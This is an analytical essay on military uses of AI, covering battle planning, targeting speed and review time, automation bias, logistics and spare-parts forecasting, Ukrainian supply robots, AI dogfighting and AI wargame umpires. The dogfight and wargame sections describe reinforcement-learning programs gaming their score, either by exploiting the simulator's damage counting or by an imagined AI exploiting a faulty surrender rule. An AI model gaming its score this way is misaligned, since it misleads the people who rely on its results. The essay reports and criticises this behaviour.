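In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans in the third round were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of those made by people. People took about 19 minutes, and the machines were up to 90 per cent faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put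 the participants under stress. The winning tool's developers had reformatted all the briefing data so that the tool could process it. The simulation also left out most of the weather, which had caused trouble in the second round, and staff added its effects by hand.

None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

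Errors in the other steps can also spoil a fast plan. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out that planners first predict what the enemy will do, and that a wrong prediction undermines every option built on it. They also note that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

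American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), and 13,000 in 38 days. They therefore averaged about 325 a day after the first day. Stanley called the campaign "using AI at scale". CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but gives no figure for the earlier period.

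These figures show how many strikes were carried out, not how fast AI selected the targets. The first day's targets included headquarters, air defences and missile sites. Many of the campaign's targets came from lists that intelligence staff had compiled over years, so well-known headquarters did not have to be found on the day of the attack. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft, tankers and missiles were available.

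Maven probably helped more with assigning so many targets to different forces and updating the list as damage reports arrived and mobile launchers appeared. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds. The White House tally cited by Klare includes totals for some types of target, such as more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, but does not show when targets were first identified. A better test of speed would be the time from detection to decision for targets not listed before the war, along with the share of those decisions that were wrong.

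### Minutes per target

The volume of strikes limits how carefully people can check them. Suppose 50 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 36,000 minutes, or 36 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day and about 7 minutes for 5,000. Requiring two people to review each target separately halves the time each reviewer can spend on it.

| Targets a day | Minutes each, one reviewer per target | Minutes each, two reviewers per target |
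| --- | --- | --- |
| 325 | 111 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 3.6 |

The figure of 50 reviewers is an assumption. The table also overstates the time available for each review, because it leaves out the time reviewers spend on targets they reject. If they rejected three nominations for every one they approved, approving 1,000 targets would require 4,000 reviews, leaving 9 minutes for each.

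But reviewers can check fixed targets before a war starts. The same 50 people working for 60 days could spend 36 hours on each of 1,000 targets. Early checks go out of date, though, as happened with the school in Minab that had once been part of a military base. In a counter-insurgency, many targets are people and vehicles that nobody could have listed months earlier, so most of the checking has to happen in the minutes before the strike.

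*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to a congressional commission by Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said. Besides time, the person pressing it needs enough information and the ability to challenge the recommendation.

### Why people accept bad advice

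Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each round. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

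People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. The differences are modest, though, and some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

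Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the first study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, but those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

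The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is close to what we would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice. In that case, many participants would already have had the right answer and no reason to switch.

Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in real targeting, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. Software could hide the box until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, though this would take some extra time. The experiments also couldn't test errors of omission, such as overlooking a civilian because no alert appeared.

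More accurate software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose better software cut wrong recommendations from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, but reviewers relaxed and accepted 40 per cent of them instead of 8 per cent. Wrong recommendations would fall by 90 per cent, but the number of wrong targets approved would only halve, from eight to four.

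### Cheaper predictions and the value of judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that such software makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means working out what to do given one's goals and values. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so armies will use more of them and need more of the good data and clear judgement that make predictions useful.

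The score of 0.71 on the tube under the tree is a prediction. If the score is reliable, there is a 29 per cent chance that the tube is something else, and the commander in the valley has to judge whether to accept that chance with a house sixty metres away. A commander can think over one such score a day, but handling 1,000 a day takes more officers or rules fixed in advance, and writing those rules also requires judgement.

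Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, and their enemies to attack their data and judgement. They foresee uncertainty and friction instead of quick robotic wars. The corps's targeting cell of 20 people doesn't show that the corps became simpler, because much of the complexity had moved outside the cell. The corps relied on a contractor to bring companies in and out of the programme, and on a new round of development every 90 days.

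The argument has two limits. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, armies may not use more of it, because a commander can use AI predictions to strike more targets with the same staff. People can also sometimes make the judgement once, in advance. A ship's crew that has decided to shoot down every incoming missile does not weigh each one, so better prediction can replace people there. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is most convincing for wars in which fighters live among civilians and a strike can defeat its own purpose.

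### When a faster decision helps

Annett (2026) claims in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making "will prove to be decisive". Speed matters when a target will soon move. Suppose a mobile launcher leaves its position 15 minutes after firing and a missile needs 8 minutes to reach it. Staff who take 19 minutes to plan the strike will miss the launcher. Software that produces a sound plan in one minute leaves six minutes to check what the target is and who is nearby. Against a headquarters that has not moved in ten years, the same software mainly allows more strikes per day.

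The best reply to critics of fast targeting is that time saved on analysis can go into deliberation, as the six spare minutes illustrate. A Canadian officer in the third DASH experiment said that AI could free time for "the human aspects of warfare". Whether it does depends on how many more targets the commander wants. On Cukor's figures, an analyst used to spend about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift on analysis. If software cut data gathering to half the shift, the analyst would have six hours for analysis, nearly 17 times as much. Each target would then get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before if there were ten times as many targets, but little more than half as much if there were thirty times as many.

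So far, American leaders have mostly described the time saved as a way to make more decisions and strike more targets. The Army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour, and Stanley measures success in Iran by targets struck. The published DASH results cover the speed, number and quality of plans, but not how long anyone deliberated. According to Defense One, Joshi criticized the Iran campaign for showing "operational excellence" without a mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Its 13,000 strikes in 38 days did not end the fighting, though a slower campaign might have done no better. In September, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support strikes at that rate for months or years.

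## Supply, maintenance and transport

Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days uses up missiles, fuel and aircraft parts, and the replacements have to reach the right bases in time. Logistics software forecasts what a force will need, helps decide where to keep it, schedules transport and revises the schedule after losses. The US military was already using AI for part of this work in 1991.

### Transport schedules from DART to Artiv

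The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) schedules the movement of people and supplies and lets planners quickly check whether a plan is feasible, according to the Wikipedia article of the same name. The article traces DART to an exercise in November 1989 that exposed bottlenecks in American military support. Developers showed officers an early version in July 1990 and later built a working prototype in eight weeks. US Transportation Command received it in 1991, as Operation Desert Storm against Iraq began.

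To check whether a transport plan is feasible, planners enter each load's weight, origin and due date, along with the capacity of the aircraft, ships, ports and roads. The software then identifies where the loads exceed capacity. Suppose a force needs 6,000 tonnes of supplies within ten days, through an airfield that can unload 12 aircraft a day carrying 50 tonnes each. At 600 tonnes a day, the airfield can unload everything just in time. If a missile attack halves its capacity after four days, only 1,800 of the remaining 3,600 tonnes will arrive on time. The software can search for another airfield or a port with spare capacity. If there isn't one, it can work out which 1,800 tonnes to send first, provided planners have entered the relative importance of supplies such as ammunition and tents.

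Artiv, a newer tool from the company DEFCON AI, plans transport networks meant to keep working under attack. In Defense One's *Can AI reduce Air Force logistics planning from days to minutes?* (2024), Colonel Bradley Rueter said the tool should finish complicated analysis in minutes instead of days. The Air Force's Air Mobility Command was then testing it, and Defense and Munitions' *DEFCON AI delivers ARTIV to Air Force* reports the company's announcement that it has delivered the tool. The predicted time saving comes from the people who built and bought Artiv, so it is weaker evidence than the Air Force's planning trials.

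### How many spare parts to pack

A US Air Force unit deploys with a package of spare parts meant to last 30 days. The American research institute RAND (2018) estimated that the Air Force spent about $4 billion a year on buying and repairing aircraft parts. Parts pile up when demand is lower than forecast, and aircraft are grounded for lack of parts when it is higher.

The simplest way to forecast demand for a spare part is to multiply its failure rate by the planned flying hours. If a pump fails once in 500 hours on average and the unit will fly 1,500 hours, planners should expect three failures. But the number of failures varies from one deployment to the next, so a unit that packs three pumps will run short about 35 per cent of the time. It needs six pumps to bring that risk below 5 per cent. Both percentages assume that failures happen independently and at a constant rate.

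*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a RAND study, compared several machine learning models trained on historical data from the A-10C attack aircraft with the Air Force's existing software, which assumes a probability distribution for failures. The existing software made poor predictions for many parts. An AI model made better predictions and was much more cost-effective. However, the old method came quite close to the AI model once the researchers updated it with data, which suggests that much of the gain came from using the records rather than from machine learning.

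To get those records, analysts had to work through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, then clean what they extracted. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, until the Air Force fixes this, AI is practical only as a proof of concept. They also advised against using AI to decide which depot should send which part to which base, because splitting the failures among many depots and bases would leave too few examples in each group for an algorithm to learn from.

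### Rare failures and unfamiliar wars

Some parts fail so rarely that their records contain almost no information about their failure rate. A part that has not failed in 20,000 flying hours may be nearly indestructible, but a part that fails once every 7,000 hours on average still has about a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long without a failure. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand for Aircraft Spare Parts using Machine Learning* (Almeida, 2026) describes the related problem of parts that nobody orders for long periods before demand suddenly peaks, which makes traditional forecasting methods unreliable.

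A model that predicts no failures among rarely failing parts can be right about nearly all of them and still leave aircraft grounded for lack of spares. Suppose a jet has 300 kinds of part that each fail on average once in 50,000 hours. During a deployment of 1,500 hours, each has only a 3 per cent chance of failing, so the model will be right about 97 per cent of the time. The unit should still expect about nine failures, and if it follows the forecast it will have no spares for them. If it packs one of each part instead, about 291 will go unused.

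Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising shortages more heavily than surpluses during training, so that the model prefers predictions that are too high. If a missing part costs 20 times as much as an unused one, it is worth packing a spare whenever the chance of needing it exceeds about 5 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed 32 to 1 to justify packing a part with a 3 per cent chance of being needed, and someone has to decide whether a grounded jet is that costly.

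War changes how often parts fail. The Air Force forecasts demand from flying hours, but *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements* found that, on certain aircraft, demand for repairable parts follows the number of sorties more closely. Landing gear is a plausible example. A unit could fly 1,500 hours as 300 five-hour missions or as 1,000 ninety-minute missions, which would involve more than three times as many landings, but a forecast based on flying hours would be the same for both. Peacetime records also contain almost no shrapnel damage. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, though regular retraining can help a model adapt once a war has begun.

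### Maintenance before the breakdown

Predictive maintenance estimates when one machine will fail, as in the valley patrol's gearbox forecast, rather than how many parts a whole fleet will need. A false alarm wastes a working part and a mechanic's time, while a missed failure can strand a vehicle on a hostile road.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the armed services had until recently made limited progress on predictive maintenance, even though the Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. The services were running pilot programmes but did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts. Officials cited cases in which forecasts may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and Super Hornet jets, but the services generally had no metrics to show whether such cases were typical.

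The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance and had closed nine of them by January 2026. Every service had put an organisation in charge of it. Six of the seven open recommendations asked the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps to set measurable goals or monitor results. Only the Navy had satisfied GAO on both.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reported in August that most Air Force efforts were still experiments or market research. Software already helps maintain the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and the B-52 bomber is due to get AI-enabled maintenance within a year. Old aircraft suit this kind of maintenance because they have decades of records. Brigadier General William Ottati, who manages transport and tanker programmes, said he asks vendors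 where their data comes from because bad data produces bad answers.

Mechanics must also be available to act on a correct forecast. The Pentagon has built an AI tool called Monument to identify which parts limit the readiness of each weapon. Patrick Kelleher, a senior Pentagon maintenance official, said that the department has too few workers to carry out its planned repairs and that there is no short-term fix (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*).

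### Supply robots in Ukraine

The best evidence from a current war comes from Ukraine, where ground robots carry ammunition, food and water over the last few kilometres to positions that drones make deadly to approach, and bring wounded soldiers back. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 203,019 such missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly figure rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, but growth has slowed, as the October figure was already 31,398 according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

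Units log each mission in Delta, Ukraine's battle management system, and specialists at the state-backed technology cluster Brave1 verify the results. Verified missions earn points that units can exchange for equipment (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). The checks make the totals more credible, but the points also encourage units to report missions they might once have left out, so some of the growth may reflect better reporting.

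Ukraine's ground robots haul a lot of cargo but rarely fight. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up 2 per cent of their tasks, and monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. The work is slow. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a unit whose single robot spent 88.5 hours on the move in a month to make 18 trips, or nearly five hours per trip.

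Robot losses are heavy. The head of Tencore, which makes the widely used TerMIT robot, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. In one rescue, six robots were destroyed before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* puts Ukrainian orders at more than 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026, when the ministry counted about 86,000 missions. That is about one robot ordered for every four missions, but the loss rate is probably lower because the fleet was growing and some orders may not have arrived.

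Ukrainian figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, but its General Staff's count since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026).

Most of these robots have a human driver. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Many of the rest follow a preset path or steer round simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions.

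Ukrainian ground robots are becoming more autonomous, within limits. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a robot drove almost 20 kilometres in November with nobody steering, along a route soldiers had scanned beforehand. The crew used the time to watch for mines and drones. Tencore's AI KIT module looks for a track, assesses whether the robot can cross the ground ahead and follows set rules if it can't. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that robots with the module completed a 17-hour combat route in late August. Tencore calls this a world first, but had said only "maybe" a few weeks earlier, according to Katola (2026) in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. The company is still working on robots that can keep going without an operator, a radio link or GPS.

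### A stock of 3,000 interceptors

Robots and forecasts do not add to a country's total stock of supplies. Suppose a country has 3,000 interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and fires 100 a day, so that its stock lasts 30 days. If software that better matches interceptors to threats cuts use by 10 per cent, the stock lasts about 33 days. To make it last 60 days without acquiring more interceptors, the country would have to halve its use.

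| New interceptors delivered per day | Days the stock lasts at 100 a day | Days at 90 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 33 |
| 30 | 43 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 100 |
| 90 | 300 | No limit |

The same saving makes the stock last three days longer with no production and 25 days longer when factories deliver 60 interceptors a day. Better allocation therefore cannot replace production, but it becomes much more valuable once production covers most of what a force uses. Placement matters too. If half the interceptors are on the wrong continent, the force at the front runs out after 15 days. Software that gets the rest there in time extends this to 30 days, the most that the whole stock allows.

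The F-35 fighter has a similar problem. Only one in four was fully mission capable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, and the plan to improve this costs $13.7 billion, including about $7.3 billion for depot-level spare parts and materials. Better forecasts could help direct that money to the right parts, but manufacturers would still have to make them.

### Longer interventions, less warning and a new target

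Better logistics could make distant interventions easier to sustain. A government that must keep ten aircraft ready overseas has to send 20 if half are ready at any time, but only 17 if maintenance software raises the share to 60 per cent. Supply robots could also keep its soldiers off dangerous roads. The evidence covers only parts of this argument. RAND found better forecasts in one aircraft's historical data, and Ukrainian units have taken people off some of the deadliest routes. In a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent, but the model was of a static front close to home. Bidochko warns that an expeditionary force would have to bring its own spares, repair teams and communications. It is still an inference that such savings would keep a government in a distant war for longer, and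 they would not necessarily make wars more frequent.

Mobilisation might also give less warning. Troop trains, fuel convoys and field hospitals have traditionally been signs that an army is preparing to fight. Faster planning alone would hide few of them. If planning takes ten days and movement takes 30, software that plans in an hour brings the attack forward by almost ten days, but satellites can still observe the 30 days of movement. Placing stocks near the front in advance would shorten that visible movement. The DLA, the Pentagon's supply agency, wants to use data to put materiel where forces need it "before the battle even begins". This is an intention, and the effect on warning time is an inference. Better detection of changes in satellite images may offset the lost warning, although a rival that notices the stocks could misread their purpose.

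Supply software also gives an enemy something new to attack. Grand-Clément's experts expected AI to increase cyber vulnerabilities, and Leftwich, Goldfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Options to Improve Supply Chain Operations*, treat cyber security as one of the risks to Air Force supply chains. Both are assessments of risk, not records of attacks on forecasting software. An intruder could cause a shortage without shutting the software down. If someone halved the pump's recorded failure rate, the software would forecast 1.5 failures instead of three and recommend packing four pumps instead of six. It would show about a 2 per cent risk of running short, when the true risk was 18 per cent.

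Battlefield evidence of interference with supply robots involves jamming, not hacking. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded systems that flood the frequencies used by Starlink, the satellite internet service. Bidochko writes that these systems mainly target drones operating far behind the front, but they also affect any ground robot that relies on Starlink, and a robot that loses its video link can be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

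## Training soldiers and rehearsing wars

Robot operators can practise losing their Starlink connection in a simulator before Russia jams the real one. Armed forces use AI to teach individual soldiers, control the enemy in simulations, and run or judge wargames, which are exercises in which people or software play out a conflict. Bad teaching may harm one soldier or unit, but a misleading wargame could influence a government's decision to fight.

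### Teaching individuals

Teaching software records what a trainee does, estimates which skills he or she still lacks, and picks the next exercise to match. In the valley simulator, a driver who spots nine of ten roadside bombs might move on to scenes at dusk, while one who spots five might repeat the daylight run.

Language models now help review exercises afterwards. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported plans for US Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups, then use a review tool that includes a language model. Such a tool could invent a fluent but false reason for a defeat, so an instructor should check its account against the simulator's log. Errors matter more when the result affects a career. Wargaming Weekly (2026), in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?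 (Part 16)*, lists the use of AI in wargames that evaluate officers. Grand-Clément's experts also worried that soldiers who rely on AI would lose skills, which is a reason to hold some exercises without it.

### How an AI opponent learns to dogfight

The best-known AI opponents fly fighter jets. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small Maryland firm called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin built the runner-up, which also beat a trained F-16 weapons instructor 5–0.

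The program learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. Fifty times per simulated second, it reads the position and speed of both aircraft and sets its own controls. Its aircraft does damage when the nose points within one degree of an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second falls linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. Training adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely.

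An untrained program would hardly ever score, because a nose pointing in a random direction comes within one degree of the opponent about once in 13,000 tries, and the distance has to be right as well. The Lockheed team therefore added points for smaller steps, such as closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low or straying into the opponent's sights. They used different scoring rules to train three programs: one that manoeuvred for position, one that took risky close shots and one that attacked more cautiously. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second.

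The program also faced increasingly hard opponents, starting with easy scripted ones. Once it won more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the program and imitations of its rivals, and more often matched it against the opponents that gave it trouble. A training run included tens of thousands of fights, and each of the three flying programs took up to a month to train.

The simulator gave the software advantages over the human pilot. Heron's program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). It could also ignore Air Force training rules, such as the ban on passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The human pilot never hit the program's aircraft, but he survived longer in each round as he tried to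 learn its methods. A good training opponent should produce such improvement, though the five rounds began from different positions, so learning may not explain all of it.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA had AI fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Kohler gives no score, so the flights are evidence that the AI could control the aircraft safely, but not that it could beat human pilots. However, DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the AI had "perfect" information.

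The 2026 tests removed part of that advantage. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a control kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Valpiani said that in this programme the AI must use the same sensors as the rest of the fleet. The AI will progress from dogfights to four-against-four combat, which a new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to master. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) described 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights of the X-62A, which used an infrared sensor to track a real T-38 jet. The company does not give the number of failed attempts or say whether the T-38 tried to escape.

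Air combat suits reinforcement learning because programmers can define what counts as winning. Insurgents who hide weapons in a village are much harder to simulate because the score would have to include what the villagers think a year later.

### Language models as players and umpires

Staff exercises need an enemy who bluffs, bargains and changes aims, and language models can play that part in words. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) describes GenWar, a laboratory planned for 2026 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where AI agents act as staff advisers or enemy leaders. ExecutiveGov reports that players can describe a move in ordinary language, which software turns into a run of AFSIM, an established military simulation. Using AFSIM to calculate the results is sensible because they can be traced to physics-based models (Johns Hopkins APL,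 2025). Those models can calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but they can't determine whether the government that lost the ship will give in. NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting its tools for classified networks and sensitive data about America's adversaries.

Other Western forces are trying similar things. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)* (2026) covers AI in wargames at Marine Corps University and in NATO games about the Arctic. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a wargame designer, rates language models as "decent (not perfect)" at playing the enemy. The designer thinks the biggest change is scale, because human games are so expensive that a scenario is normally run only once or twice, while software can run it thousands of times.

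Much of the public information about Chinese forces comes from state media and research papers. Global Times reported in 2021 that an AI opponent had shot down a Chinese pilot in a simulator. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that researchers at a Chinese military college had built for large wargames and confined to the laboratory. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the language model DeepSeek in a system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The system assessed about 200 scenarios a second, so the language model probably did not reason about each one. These reports do not show what ordinary Chinese units use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT, a Chinese military system,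 only as a demonstration.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that even a language model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. This objection matters most when a game is meant to show how people decide, and less in a first rehearsal meant to find a gap in the fuel plan. Researchers have also let language models play both sides, as League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, did with a border dispute between nuclear powers.

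A wargame also needs someone to decide whether each move succeeds. Prussian wargames used tables and dice for this in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. AI may be able to make these decisions quickly. Small Wars Journal credits the US Air Force's DASH experiments with cutting umpiring from hours to minutes, but the published results measured planning instead.

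Epstein (2026, *Thumb on the scale*) tested how consistent AI umpires are, using 378 moves from nine games about a cyber incident. In these games, a player states a move's chance of success, the umpire converts it into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so any change in the outcome came from the umpire. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. An AI umpire working without the rulebook set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the move failed.

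Running the same AI a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number on its own. In the latter case, switching to another company's AI changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same one, and nine games are too few to confirm a difference that small.

A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. The success rate did not show most of these changes, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein reran an umpire. For a finding that depended on 190 rulings, that number changed in only one rerun, by one game. The panel's members could answer "not sure",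 but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein measured consistency but not correctness, and made no comparison with human umpires, who might be no more consistent. The game was also not military. Still, the result supports starting from written rules and running the umpire at least twice before briefing a general on the outcome.

### A wrong assumption, rehearsed 10,000 times

A government whose neighbour has 120 rocket launchers near a disputed border might ask its staff whether four days of air strikes would end the rocket fire. To simulate this, a programmer would have to specify when the neighbour's leaders would give up. Without data, she might write a rule that they ask for a ceasefire once they have lost 60 launchers.

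The software then runs 10,000 campaigns with different weather, missile accuracy and hiding places. In 9,700 of them, the strikes destroy at least 60 launchers within four days. The staff report a 97 per cent chance of a ceasefire, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. That margin accounts for random variation between runs but not for possible error in the programmer's guess, which is the same in every run.

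| Chance that the leaders fight on after losing 60 launchers | Runs ending in a ceasefire | Margin of error with 10,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (the programmer's guess) | 97% | ±0.3 points |
| 25% | 73% | ±0.9 points |
| 50% | 49% | ±1.0 points |
| 75% | 24% | ±0.8 points |

A million runs would make the margins of error ten times smaller but leave the percentages almost unchanged. Pope and colleagues found that differences of about a millionth between computer chips could add up over a simulated dogfight and turn a win into a loss, so a single run means little. Repeating the simulation protects against this kind of luck, but it can't correct a faulty rule that every run shares.

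An AI player can make the problem worse by learning to exploit the rule. It might concentrate on the 60 launchers that are easiest to reach, and the staff might present this as a strategy the AI had discovered. Wood and colleagues list the development of new tactics and doctrine as a separate use of military AI, where this error would be especially harmful. In the dogfights, two of Lockheed's programs similarly learned to attack from every side, even head-on, because their score ignored the angle of attack. The simulator had no bullets and no sensor errors, so such attacks succeeded partly because of how it counted damage.

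The easiest remedy is to change the rule and run the simulation again, as in the table. A staff that did this would report that the result depends almost entirely on whether the neighbour's leaders give up, a judgement that should come from people who know those leaders.

### Data from one war for the next

Records from combat can replace some of the guesses used in training and rehearsal. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced plans to let allies train their AI models on Ukrainian combat data.

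A strike drone's video shows a vehicle, the approach and sometimes the moment of impact. Labelled frames from the video can train recognition or guidance software, and drones with the improved software then record more training video. The same video could make simulated enemies more realistic, for example by showing how long a tank crew takes to hide after hearing a drone. But a thousand people watching eight hours a day would need 250 days to watch two million hours of video. Software therefore has to select much of the footage that people label, and it may keep skipping the objects it recognises worst.

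The collection is also a biased sample of war. It shows mostly Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, and Maven's drop in accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests that such training can transfer poorly to other places. A drone that loses its video link just before impact may leave no record of a miss, so the archive could make attacks under jamming look more successful than they were. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a system to one setting can make it perform worse in other environments, even ones it was trained on.

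They also fear that governments will seek out conflicts to test their systems in, because peacetime trials reveal too little. They name no war that began this way. Sharing data might weaken the motive, since Ukraine's allies can learn from combat without fighting. But it also gives those allies a stake in the war.

### Whether rehearsal breeds overconfidence

War is puzzling because both sides could usually avoid its costs by agreeing to roughly the settlement that fighting would produce. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 modelling study, discusses a long-standing explanation, that leaders overrate their chances of winning. Imagine two states that dispute territory worth 100, and a war that would cost each 20. If both correctly expect to win half the time, each values the war at 30, and any division that gives each side more than 30 is better for both. If each believes it has an 80 per cent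 chance, each values the war at 60. No division of 100 gives both sides 60, so they fight. Critics of AI rehearsal fear that thousands of simulated victories will lead leaders to overrate their chances.

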